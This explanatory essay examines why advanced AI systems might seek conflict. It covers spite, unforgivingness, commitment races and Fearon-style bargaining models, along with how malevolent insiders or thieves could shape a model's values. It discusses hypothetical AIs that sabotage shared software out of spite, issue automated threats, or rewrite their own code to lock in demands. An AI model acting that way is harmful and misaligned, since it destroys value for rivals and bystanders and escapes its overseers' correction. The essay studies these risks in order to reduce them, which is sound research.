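# Why an advanced AI might seek conflict: malevolent human influence and other sources

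## What are conflict-seeking behaviour and malevolence?

Conflict-seeking behaviour means starting, escalating or prolonging a conflict when a settlement is available. It concerns AI risk researchers because advanced AI systems may come to bargain, compete and make threats for companies and states, or for themselves, and a fight between capable systems could destroy a great deal. A system might seek conflict because malevolent people, meaning cruel or ruthless ones, shaped its values. It might also do so without their influence, because training can reward hostility by accident, and an ordinary commitment to justice or loyalty can leave an agent unwilling to compromise.

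Suppose that two AI systems, run by rival companies, share a data centre and negotiate over a month of its computing time. The second system offers an even split. The first refuses and corrupts the scheduling software, so that neither company gets anything. At least five motives fit these facts:

- The first system values its rival's loss, and half the computing time was worth less to it than the rival going without.
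- The rival broke an earlier deal, and the first system wants to make it pay.
- The rival got its claim on the data centre by fraud, and the first system holds that nobody should profit from fraud, whatever the cost of stopping it.
- The first system had threatened to wreck the software unless it got 70% of the time, and had set the threat to run automatically so that the rival would believe it. The rival did not give way.
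- The company behind the first system told it to deny the rival any computing time at any price. The system has no stake of its own.

The outcome looks the same in all five cases, but the systems differ in what they would have done under other conditions. The bluffing system would have taken half if it had known that its rival would stand firm, the obedient one would have taken half under another owner, and the vengeful one would have settled with a stranger. An observer who sees only the outcome cannot tell these systems apart, which is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) points out that developers will sometimes want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour. A useful test must therefore distinguish a system that is right to punish from one that likes punishing, and the paper lists such tests among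 the problems still to solve.

### Conflict and the preferences behind it

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines costly conflict as an outcome that is inefficient in hindsight, meaning there was another outcome that every agent involved prefers. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) Agents that don't value conflict for its own sake can still end up in it. They may be unsure how strong or determined the other side is, they may be unable to commit to a peace deal, or each may commit to terms that the other has already ruled out. The failed bluff in the data centre is an example of the last.

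The bargaining range, which is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, depends on each side's preferences. Conflict-prone preferences are those that shrink the set of settlements an agent prefers to fighting. A taste for risk is one example, since an agent that likes gambles is more willing to risk what it has for a chance of winning. Macé and colleagues add an excessive concern for honour or status. Neither of these involves ill will. Spite also shrinks the set, because harm to the other side partly makes up for the spiteful agent's own losses.

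Clifton places two extremes at the far end of the scale. In pure spite, an agent behaves as though its goal were to minimise another agent's utility. In unforgivingness, an agent would rather punish indefinitely than accept any settlement other than the one it demanded. Even without a grudge, two unforgiving agents that disagree about fair terms will punish each other indefinitely, as if they had committed to doing so. Clifton thinks it quite unlikely, on the face of it, that an agent would lose nothing by its own standards from conflict. Milder degrees of conflict-seeking are the more realistic worry, because they make uncertainty, weak commitments and incompatible demands more dangerous.

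Extreme cases can also fall outside the definition of costly conflict. If the first system in the data centre prefers the wreck to every possible division, no settlement exists that both sides like better, so by Clifton's definition this is not costly conflict. It is still a disaster for the rival and for everyone who needed the computing time. The broader term "conflict-seeking behaviour" covers this case because it requires only that a settlement was on offer.

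Writers use "conflict-prone" and "conflict-seeking" loosely, sometimes for the same preferences. In *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, Buhler (2023) separates "strong" from "weak" conflict-seeking preferences, whereas Clifton would describe a spectrum of conflict-proneness. From here on, "conflict-prone" covers the whole spectrum, and "conflict-seeking preferences" means only its strong end, where an agent values conflict, punishment or another's loss for its own sake. A system can therefore show conflict-seeking behaviour without having conflict-seeking preferences, as the bluffing system did.

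Spite needs more care than the other terms because different fields define it differently. Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. General spite is directed at anyone, vengeful spite at those the agent believes have wronged it or broken a norm, and group-specific spite at members of some group. They interpret the evidence about humans as showing that an unconditional wish to seriously harm others is rare, that equally severe hostility towards outsiders is more common, and that a wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is found everywhere.

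Biologists and psychologists often define spite by the act instead. *What is malevolence?*, a survey of research on harmful personality traits, cites a definition of spite as behaviour that harms others and leaves the actor worse off. The bluffing system acted spitefully by this definition when its threat took effect, since it lost its own share too, but not by the motive-based one. A system that harms a rival simply because it values the harm, without losing anything itself, is spiteful only by the motive-based definition. That definition is better for predicting what an AI will do next, since a system that values the harm has a reason to cause it again even when a bluff would gain nothing.

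The same distinction applies to punishment. A system that retaliates against cheats to keep later partners honest is using punishment as a tool. It has a reason to stop once there is nobody left to deter, and a deterrent that took less effort would serve it just as well. Retributivism, by contrast, is valuing harm to perceived wrongdoers for its own sake. Philosophers also use the word for a theory of justified punishment, and *What is malevolence?* observes that a person can accept that theory on intellectual grounds without having a vindictive temper.

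In people, it is hard to separate vengeance as a means from vengeance as an end. The most likely reason humans are vengeful is that vengeance deterred attackers. Yet Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and others which found that people do not seem to consciously weigh deterrence when they take revenge, and may take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. If that finding holds up, vengefulness arose because it was useful but now operates partly independently of that use.

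### Malevolence in people

In this debate, "malevolence" primarily describes people. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) applies the word to people who show clear signs of at least some highly elevated traits from the "dark tetrad", four traits that psychologists have studied at length. Machiavellianism is manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Sadism is pleasure in inflicting suffering. Researchers also study other traits, including spitefulness and vengefulness.

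People who score high on one dark trait, such as egoism or spitefulness, tend to score high on others. In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that a single disposition, the dark factor of personality (D), underlies all of these traits. According to the University of Copenhagen's summary, *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, the evidence came from three online surveys with more than 2,500 participants in total. Scores on nine dark traits were correlated, much as a person's scores on different intelligence tests are. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) defines D as a general tendency to maximise one's own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", together with beliefs that justify doing so, for example that the world is a competitive jungle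 or that stupid people deserve to be exploited.

That definition covers different attitudes to harm. Someone high in D may hardly notice the harm, which Moshagen and colleagues associate with psychopathy. Someone else may notice it and not care, as in Machiavellianism. A sadist gains something from the harm itself, and only this attitude amounts to spite. An AI that took on the outlook of a Machiavellian executive might readily lie and exploit, but it would still accept a good settlement because it places no value on the rival's loss. Showing that malevolent people shaped a system is therefore not enough to show that the system has conflict-seeking preferences.

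Not all psychologists accept D. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* mentions two rival accounts, in which the dark traits share either low honesty-humility or low agreeableness, dimensions from two different standard models of personality. On all three accounts, though, the traits overlap, so a person with one of them probably has others.

All of these traits come in degrees, so any line between malevolent people and the rest is partly arbitrary. *What is malevolence?* reports answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a 16-item questionnaire for D. About 21% agreed or strongly agreed that they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would receive two. Nearly 17% said they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant joining them in hell. Single items are weak evidence, because some people answer in jest and others conceal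 what they think, but the figures suggest that a little spite is fairly common.

Dark traits are also compatible with sincere moral conviction. Stalin very likely had them to a high degree, yet he risked prison and death several times for the communist cause. A narcissist may sincerely believe that he alone can save the world and that anyone who stands in his way deserves to be crushed. If an AI built by such a person fights for his cause and refuses all compromise, his character and his ideology could each explain its behaviour, which makes it hard to know which to blame.

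Benign values, by contrast, are those that most people would endorse and that contain no wish to harm others for its own sake, such as fairness, loyalty and keeping promises. This definition depends on a value's content, not its effects. If only values that led to peace counted as benign, the claim that benign values never cause conflict would be true by definition.

Retributivism is hard to classify under this scheme. It includes a wish to harm wrongdoers for its own sake, so it is not a benign value, but many decent people endorse it without being malevolent. A concern for justice is benign if it aims to stop a wrong or make the wrongdoer compensate the victim. Some values that could make an AI fight are therefore not benign, but they are also not evidence that whoever supplied them is malevolent.

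### How a language model gets its dispositions

The AI systems that researchers can test today are mostly language models, and several stages shape their dispositions. In pretraining, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of human writing. The resulting model can continue the text of a peace treaty or the story of a blood feud, and it has no very settled character. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples, often conversations in which an assistant answers as the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or takes actions, a human rater or an automatic procedure scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Finally, instructions given at the time of use, including standing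 orders from the company that deploys the model, steer its behaviour without changing its parameters.

A disposition towards conflict could enter at any of these points, and where it enters affects how long it lasts. Hostility caused by an instruction normally ends when the instruction is removed. If training has built the hostility into the parameters, it is present in every copy of the model, whoever uses it, though it may show only in some circumstances.

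A system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and a system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. Intent alignment gives no protection against a malevolent principal. The obedient system in the data centre wrecked the software because it was intent-aligned. A misaligned system might be hostile, or it might just have a different goal.

### The question of cause

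Althaus and Baumann (2020) were mainly concerned with dictators and other powerful people, and discussed AI as one of the technologies that could make such people far more dangerous. They warned in passing that AI systems might inherit some of these people's values or habits, such as a greater willingness to make threats and carry them out. The 2022 series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, treats conflict as a technical problem for capable AI agents, whoever builds them. Clifton's part of the series names two possible origins of conflict-prone preferences in AI that don't require a malevolent person, namely training environments that reward such preferences and mistaken inferences from data about human preferences.

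The two lines of work came together in 2023. In January, Buhler described how someone malevolent might get control of a powerful AI system, for instance by working at a leading laboratory or stealing the system from one, and treated this as a risk factor for conflict between AIs as well as a direct danger. In September, Macé and colleagues published their report on spite for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies worst-case outcomes from AI. They proposed reducing spite in AI systems, whatever its source.

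Buhler also raised two questions about the whole approach: whether malevolent influence really has a strong causal effect on whether an AI ends up with conflict-seeking preferences, and whether very different values could lead to the same result. Background checks and tight security at AI companies would remove much of the danger if malevolent influence has a large effect and little else does, but would leave most of it in place if careless training or well-meant values contribute just as much. The danger from malevolence also depends on how often malevolent people gain such influence.

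History is a poor guide to either answer. Althaus and Baumann see a correlation between the malevolence of autocratic rulers and the harm done under them, but they acknowledge that political instability or extremist ideology may matter more than anyone's personality. They also note that historians may be quicker to notice dark traits in leaders who did great harm. And we can't observe how the twentieth century would have gone if Stalin had been kinder.

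An experimenter can do something close to that with a language model, because models can be copied exactly. To test for cause, the experimenter could fine-tune one copy of a model on the writings of a manipulative, vengeful adviser, and a second copy on the same amount of advice from an ordinary adviser, on the same subjects and of the same quality. Both copies would then go through several hundred negotiations in which a fair split is always on offer, and the experimenter would count how often each copy refuses it. Without the second copy, a rise in refusals might come from fine-tuning itself, or from training on bad advice of any sort. A third copy, fine-tuned on the advice of a kindly person with strict views about justice, would provide evidence on Buhler's second question.

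Counting refusals measures behaviour but doesn't reveal the motive. To learn about preferences, the experimenter also has to change the situation. In one version, the experimenter would tell the model that it will never deal with this partner again and that nobody will hear of what it does, so punishment can't deter anyone. In another, the model could reduce the other side's share without gaining anything itself. If a copy keeps punishing under both conditions without being told to, that is some evidence of spite.

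## How do an agent's preferences change the chance of conflict?

To judge the effect of spite, we first need to know why agents fight even when they bear each other no ill will. Fearon (1995) asked this about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Both sides know beforehand that war will destroy lives and wealth, so they should be able to agree on a settlement close to the result they expect from war and avoid those losses.

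He gives the example of two people dividing $100. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less the $20), so any split that gives both people at least $31 is better for both. A leader's expectation of profiting from a war therefore doesn't explain the war, because some settlement should be more profitable still. An explanation has to show what kept the two sides from reaching that settlement.

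Fearon writes that war is wasteful "[u]nless states enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake", and he then sets that case aside. Spite and retributivism make that case relevant again, but they act in addition to the ordinary causes of conflict.

### How agents miss a settlement

Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other side doesn't. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they conceded little over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his forces had an even chance if they attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian strength in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. If the Russians had known all this, they might have offered more. But they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and a convincing account of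 how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

Asking the other side what it would do doesn't help much either. Fearon analyses a simple game in which one state makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. He shows that letting the second state first make an announcement with no direct consequences changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as the first state doesn't choose its demand at random. A state that would never fight has every reason to make the same announcement as one that would, so the first state learns nothing from it. Mobilising an army is more convincing, because a bluffer would hesitate to do it, but doing so itself makes war more likely.

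A deal can also fail because nobody can enforce it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't build trust as they might between merchants, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person dies.

A coming shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose that company A's AI system will be far stronger next year than company B's. A's system might promise to demand little from B's later in return for not being attacked now. But once it is stronger, it will have good reason to demand more, and B's system can foresee this. Fearon points out that the declining side strikes early because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*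 applies Fearon's reasoning to states and argues that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the run-up to advanced AI.

Fearon thinks that stakes that seem impossible to split, such as a throne, are rarely the real obstacle to a deal, because the parties can usually add a payment, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. But drawing lots raises the problem of enforcement again. Clifton observes that the loser of a lottery over a holy site has no reason to give it up unless something makes the result binding. Powell (2006) likewise argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem and not a separate cause of war.

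Fearon assumes that states will coordinate on an efficient outcome if one is available to them. Clifton drops this assumption, so conflict can also arise when agents bind themselves to incompatible demands. Anthony DiGiovanni's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), describes two AIs that can each build a successor bound to demand 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and then no division can satisfy them both.

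Such commitments are tempting because making them first gives an advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must now swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that this temptation generally applies to agents who judge actions purely by their consequences. They give in to credible threats and threaten anyone they think will give in. Whoever commits first therefore gets most of what it wants, which gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought the matter through.

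Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies heavily, wanting only to protect themselves. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two mathematical rules for dividing gains, and they can give different answers. When the AGIs meet many years later, their old resolutions force them into all-out war.

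Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent that sees this danger and wants to think longer may commit too soon, because others may commit while it waits. People today rarely carry out ruinous threats, but he points out that they can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AI might do so by altering its own code. He is not certain that the problem is big. It would also shrink if many agents resisted bullies regardless of the consequences, because early threats would then mostly lead to damaging fights.

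### Would more capable systems avoid conflict?

Better bargaining technology could remove some of these obstacles. The "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", a name Clifton and colleagues credit to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with each other. This is plausible because an AI could give its counterpart a copy of itself to inspect, and two AIs could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

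Agents may disclose their strength without being forced to. If agents can prove how strong they are, the strongest will do so to make others give way. The next strongest then gain by proving their strength too, so that they aren't mistaken for weaker agents. This continues until any agent that discloses nothing is assumed to be weak. The process can stop if proving strength also reveals a vulnerability. Clifton suggests that both agents could then make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the bargain requires.

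Clifton, writing with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, nevertheless gives three reasons why greater capability might not be enough:

- Making oneself more transparent may take time and effort, and an AI that spends them may fall dangerously behind its rivals.
- The ability to start a destructive conflict may arrive well before the ability to design successors or to examine a rival's inner workings. Early systems might then be little better than people at solving these problems.
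- There may be computational limits on disclosure. A complex civilisation's willingness to fight might have no short description, so that others could discover it only by running expensive simulations.

The points about falling behind and the order in which abilities arrive apply during a transition period, and they are weaker if cooperative abilities arrive early. The point about computational limits would still apply afterward, but it is the most speculative of the three.

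Incompatible commitments are harder to remove, since agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to, however good they are at disclosure. Partial progress could even make matters worse, because more credible commitments may encourage agents to make more threats, some of which they will then have to carry out. Clifton says that CLR's internal modelling supports this, though the essay doesn't give details.

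One proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever their original strategies were. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the players are programs that can read one another. Each program has a default way of bargaining and a rule for renegotiating the outcome. If all the rules pick the same improvement on the default outcome, the programs adopt it. Otherwise, they keep their defaults. For instance, two systems that both demanded 60% might replace the resulting fight with a lottery that has the same odds as the fight. DiGiovanni sees it as an advantage that nobody has to give up bargaining power or agree on what is fair. But he warns that AIs or the people directing them might first lock in commitments that rule out such arrangements.

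These arguments show that capable agents could still fight, but not how often they would. Clifton and colleagues expect people to disagree mostly about how likely and how large such conflicts would be.

### How spite narrows the bargaining range

Fearon's model can also be used to calculate the effect of spite. The two AI systems that share a data centre, A and B, are dividing a month of computing time, which counts as 1. If they fight, A wins the month with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. The fight itself leaves A worse off by cA and B worse off by cB. Both systems know these numbers, both are indifferent to risk, and any division is possible.

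A fight leaves A with p − cA on average, so A accepts any share of at least that much. The fight leaves B with 1 − p − cB, so B lets A have any share up to p + cB. The bargaining range is therefore as wide as the total cost of fighting, cA + cB. If each side is equally likely to win and a fight costs each 0.1, or three days, A accepts 12 days or more and B concedes up to 18.

The model does not include spite. The following extension adds it as an illustration with invented numbers, and is not a published result. Each agent's utility is its own payoff minus s times the other's payoff. An agent with s = 0 is indifferent to its rival's payoff, while one with s = 0.5 will give up a day if its rival loses more than two days as a result. Respondents to the D questionnaire who would take one punch so that someone they disliked received two have an s of at least 0.5 towards that person.

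If A gets a share x in a settlement, its utility is x − sA(1 − x). If the two sides fight, its expected utility is (p − cA) − sA(1 − p − cB). Setting these equal gives the smallest share that A will accept:

p − (cA − sA·cB) / (1 + sA)

The same steps for B give the largest share that it will let A have:

p + (cB − sB·cA) / (1 + sB)

The width of the bargaining range is the difference between the two:

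(cA + cB)(1 − sA·sB) / ((1 + sA)(1 + sB))

Spite changes A's calculation in two ways. B's cost, cB, now offsets part of A's own cost. A also cares more about each day in dispute because winning a day also denies it to B, hence the division by 1 + sA. Macé and colleagues describe both effects in words.

With even odds and costs of 0.1 on each side, the results are:

| Spite of A | Spite of B | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width of range |
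|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.467 | 0.600 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The range shrinks from six days to four when one side is moderately spiteful, and to two when both are. It disappears only when sA times sB reaches 1, so spite on one side alone never eliminates it, however strong. If both have s = 1, each values the other's loss as much as its own gain, so their interests are wholly opposed and no outcome can be better for both than a fight.

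Unforgivingness affects the range differently, because an unforgiving system ignores what it would lose by fighting. If it demands 60%, it will accept nothing less. A moral refusal to concede can have the same effect without any spite.

### Spite combined with uncertainty

If A and B know all the numbers, they can settle whether the range of deals acceptable to both spans two days of computing time or six. In this model, spite therefore leads to fights only when one of the ordinary causes of conflict is also present.

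Suppose, again purely for illustration, that A doesn't know how much a fight would harm B, and considers any amount from 0 to C equally likely. A makes one demand, and B must either accept it or fight. Only A is spiteful, so there is a single s.

Let d be the amount by which A's demand exceeds p. B fights if its cost is less than d, so the chance of a fight is d/C. Compared with a settlement at p, A's expected gain in utility is:

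(1 + s)·d·(1 − d/C) − cA·d/C + s·d²/(2C)

The first term is what A gains if B gives way. The second is A's own expected cost of fighting, and the third is the value that A places on the cost to B. A chooses the d that makes the total as large as possible, which means setting its derivative with respect to d to zero. The resulting chance of a fight is:

(1 + s − cA/C) / (2 + s)

Let A's cost be 0.1 and C be 0.4, so that in a fight A loses three days and B loses up to twelve. The chance of a fight is 37.5% without spite, 50% at s = 0.5, and 58% at s = 1. If the odds of winning are even, A demands 19.5 days without spite, 21 at s = 0.5, and 22 at s = 1. The figure without spite is a special case of a result that Fearon proves for a wide class of assumptions about B's cost.

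More than a third of these encounters end in a fight even though neither side wishes the other harm. If A knew B's cost exactly, it would demand the most that B would concede, and they would not fight at any level of s. In this model, spite makes a fight more likely only when A is uncertain about B's cost. The same is probably true of incompatible commitments, because two agents that must each guess which terms the other will accept have more room for error when the range of acceptable terms spans six days than when it spans two.

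Fearon reached a similar conclusion about military technology that favours whoever strikes first. He argues that a large enough advantage could in principle make every peace agreement unenforceable, but finds it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable agreements and so aggravate other causes of war.

The percentages depend on the invented costs and on the rule that A makes only one demand. The model also simplifies by holding s fixed. A vengeful system might have no spite until its rival refuses an offer or attacks. Its bargaining range would then shrink during the dispute, and a fight that began through bad luck would become harder to stop.

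### Can spite keep the peace?

A reputation for vindictiveness can deter attacks, since few people start a fight with someone who will hurt them even if they get hurt themselves. On this view, a spiteful AI might face fewer challenges and so end up in fewer conflicts.

To test this, we can reverse the roles in the last example, so that A still makes the demand but has no spite, while B has s = 0.5. If A knows about B's spite, it lowers its demand from 19.5 days to 17. The chance of a fight stays at 37.5%, because A's smaller demand offsets B's greater readiness to fight. But spite raises B's average share after costs from 11.3 days to 12.9. Training might select for spite partly because of this kind of advantage.

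The objection is stronger if A can choose whether to start a dispute. Suppose A could keep 15 days without a dispute. Its expected gain from challenging B is 1.7 days if B has no spite, but only about three hours if B is known to be spiteful. If starting a dispute has even a modest downside of its own, A will challenge a rival without spite but leave a known spiteful one alone, so spite can prevent some conflicts.

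Spite protects B only if A can see it. If A wrongly believes that B has no spite, it demands 19.5 days as before, and the chance of a fight rises from 37.5% to 69%. B then averages 10.8 days, less than if it had no spite. Spite also protects a system only when another system is making the demands. When the spiteful system makes them, the chance of a fight goes up to 50%, as in the earlier example. A system can also deter attacks without spite if others believe that it will retaliate.

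The opposite worry is that removing spite could leave an AI open to exploitation. Macé and colleagues take seriously that their proposal could backfire this way, because misaligned competitors might offer worse deals to an aligned AI that they perceive as less spiteful. In the example with B, losing a visible reputation for spite leaves it with about a day and a half less computing time.

Macé and colleagues reply that the effect is probably small, because other agents will tend to underreact to changes in an AI's spitefulness. Those agents may know little about what determines the AI's preferences, or they may have made commitments that don't depend on how spiteful it is. Macé and colleagues also expect efforts against spite to matter most where alignment fails. In that case, the AI that becomes easier to exploit would be misaligned anyway, so exploiting it would not set back human values.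 Overall, they judge that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

The point about underreaction is persuasive as long as AI systems can't inspect each other. It is an equally strong argument against relying on spite to deter attackers, since a rival that can't detect spite won't fear it. If systems learn to inspect each other, exploitation is a more serious concern. But an AI without spite could then show its rival a binding policy of refusing bad offers, although such policies create a risk that the two sides will make incompatible commitments.

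The point about alignment is weaker. Developers would have to act against spite during training, before they know whether alignment will succeed, so the change would also affect aligned systems. Those systems might still benefit overall from being less spiteful. Macé and colleagues note that spite could make aligned AIs less willing to ally with each other, and such alliances might deter a misaligned AI better than any one system's reputation for spite.

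## How could malevolent people shape an AI's values?

To make an AI seek conflict, a malevolent person first has to gain influence over it and use that influence to try to change its values. Training then has to produce the trait the person wanted, or one close to it, and that trait has to make the system less willing to settle. Suppose a vindictive executive at one of the data-centre companies thinks the company's negotiating system is too soft, and decides to train it on his own emails to suppliers. The system won't end up seeking conflict if a colleague blocks the change, if it picks up his tone but not his grudges, or if it learns to drive a hard bargain but still takes the best deal on offer.

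### Routes to influence

Buhler lays out the possible routes with two imaginary projects. AliceLab leads the field, has no ill intent, and is close to deploying an AI called Alice. RedQueenLab belongs to someone malevolent, perhaps working alone in a bedroom, and its AI is the Red Queen. A person with strong conflict-seeking preferences could pass them on to one of these AIs in four ways:

- The person already has authority over Alice, either as a decisive employee of AliceLab or through a political institution that can coerce the company.
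- An outsider breaks in and corrupts Alice in a way that nobody can undo.
- RedQueenLab steals crucial secrets from AliceLab, or gets them from a criminal who did, and uses them to build the Red Queen.
- RedQueenLab is a serious competitor all along and needs no stolen secrets.

The routes through RedQueenLab also work only if no other AI overpowers the Red Queen as soon as it appears. Someone with authority over Alice doesn't face that obstacle and has no security to defeat. That person need not hold a senior position. Althaus and Baumann point out that some proposals for aligning AI rely on a person or panel whose feedback guides a series of increasingly capable systems. Whoever gives that feedback could have enormous influence over how the systems turn out.

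Buhler also considers people with weak preferences for conflict. Developers might ask an AI to act on what such a person would want after long reflection, and that reflection might strengthen a grudge instead of weakening it. Training might also go wrong and produce an AI harsher than the person. Or the person might not care about passing on any values, and might try to reverse Alice's values or build an AI to oppose Alice.

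In Buhler's breakdown, reversal is only this dangerous if Alice cares about welfare, and cares more when more welfare is at stake. The reverse of that goal is general spite, a desire for as much harm as possible. If Alice's goal were just to follow its operator's instructions, the reversed system would probably be useless, and its owner would switch it off.

Buhler argues that errors in copying a malevolent person's values into an AI would give us little protection. A small error in copying good values could lose most of what made them good, but a flawed copy of cruel values could still be very bad, and even worse than anything the original person would have agreed to. This seems right for extreme cruelty but is less clear for milder traits, since a failed attempt to make a system vengeful might only make it rude.

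A leader can also contribute to a hostile AI without trying to give it particular values. Althaus and Baumann note that psychopathy in particular is associated with extreme risk-taking, so a malevolent person in charge of an AI project is more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. Buhler adds that such a person would care less about preventing conflict-seeking preferences from arising by accident. If tests showed that the company's negotiating system sometimes wrecked deals after an insult, a reckless manager might not delay the launch as a careful one would.

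On this indirect route, the AI's hostility need not resemble the leader's. It could come from a badly designed training environment that someone else built. But many people who aren't malevolent also cut corners, because they are short of money or afraid of losing a race, so this route is only partly a reason to worry about malevolence in particular.

### Do malevolent people gain power and start fights?

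Althaus and Baumann suggest that people with elevated dark traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. People high in Machiavellianism or narcissism often want power or fame, and a willingness to betray others can help someone gain a leadership position. They also cite a study in which experts rated politicians with autocratic tendencies significantly higher than the average politician on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, though they warn that the experts may have been biased.

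Malevolent people can be overrepresented in senior posts and still be rare there. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of people are highly malevolent and that they are three times as likely as others to reach a senior post. They would hold about 3% of senior posts. But if 20 people in senior posts at a company could each alter its AI's values alone, and their characters were independent, the chance that at least one of them was malevolent would be about 46%. Rules that require several people to approve a change therefore matter even if almost everyone at the company is decent.

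Several studies of American presidents examine whether such people make conflict more likely once they have power. These studies use the same set of personality ratings, which three researchers assembled in 2000. The researchers asked experts who had each written at least one book on a president to answer more than 200 questions about him.

*Who Ups the Ante?* (Gallagher, 2010) compared these ratings with American uses of force over 224 quarters, most of them after the Second World War, controlling for unemployment, inflation, national power and several other factors. Going from a president one standard deviation below average in excitement seeking to one the same distance above raised the probability of a use of force in a given quarter by 38%. The same change in altruism lowered it by 35%. For comparison, the effect of American power was 54% and that of unemployment was 36%.

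In *Presidential Personality*, the published article that followed, Gallagher and Allen (2014) also report that presidents high in excitement seeking were more likely to use force. Neither study measured dark traits. Excitement seeking is very different from spite, although low altruism is closer to it. Gallagher also found, against her own prediction, that more deliberate presidents were more likely to use force when an opportunity arose. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a leader who thinks before acting will be peaceful.

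The political scientist John Harden used the same ratings to study narcissism, a dark trait. He scored 19 presidents who served between 1897 and 2009, treating high assertiveness and excitement seeking and low modesty, compliance and straightforwardness as signs of narcissism. His first study concerned disputes that the United States started with another great power without seeking support from allies. A dispute could be a threat or a display of force without any fighting. According to *U.S. Presidents' narcissism linked to international conflict* (Ohio State University, 2021), the chance of at least one such dispute in a given year was about 4% after controlling for other factors. It was around 29% for the most narcissistic presidents and below 1% for the least.

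A second study, on how long wars last, found that the eight US presidents with above-average narcissism spent an average of 613 days at war, compared with 136 days for the other eleven (Grabmeier, 2022, *US presidential narcissism linked to longer wars*). An earlier version of the study, *Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration* (Harden, 2021), also estimated the likelihood of being at war in any given year. That estimate implies that each additional standard deviation of narcissism multiplied the odds by about 3.6.

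These effects are large but rest on very few cases. The study of war length covers only 11 wars. Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, who fought the same war, account for 59% of the days at war in the more narcissistic group. Without them, the group's average falls from 613 days to 332 for the remaining six presidents. Some presidents also don't fit the pattern. Theodore Roosevelt had the second-highest narcissism score and no days at war as president, while Harry Truman scored below average and had 1,063. When Harden checked the result with another kind of statistical model, no variable reached the usual threshold for significance in most versions, though narcissism often came close.

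The agreement between Harden and Gallagher is also weaker support than it looks, because they used the same experts' ratings and excitement seeking is part of Harden's narcissism score. Those experts knew which presidents had gone to war. The researchers asked them to describe each man as he was five years before taking office, but it's hard to describe the younger Johnson without being influenced by Vietnam. *American presidents, their personal and psychological characteristics*, a study from Iowa State University, concluded instead that a president's personal characteristics may reveal little about his readiness to use force. It too warns about the small number of presidents.

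Malevolence might have a stronger effect in dictators because they face fewer constraints, but dictators are harder to study. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that political instability and the absence of the rule of law make dictatorship possible and also favour people who are willing to murder their rivals. An unstable country could therefore get both a malevolent ruler and a war without the ruler causing the war. Power may also corrupt people who were decent when they gained it. In favour of an effect, they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risks such as war "fairly weak", and are only somewhat confident of the connection.

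Harden argues that narcissistic leaders prolong wars because they take negotiations personally. When the other side rejects their efforts, they refuse, out of spite, to revise the terms they would accept. He contrasts Eisenhower, who left the talks over Korea to his negotiators, with Nixon, who in his memoirs described a North Vietnamese offensive as a test of himself. If he is right, a trait other than spite can produce spite during a dispute. But two case studies can only illustrate this mechanism, and Harden presents them as a check on whether it is plausible.

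### What could influence over a model achieve?

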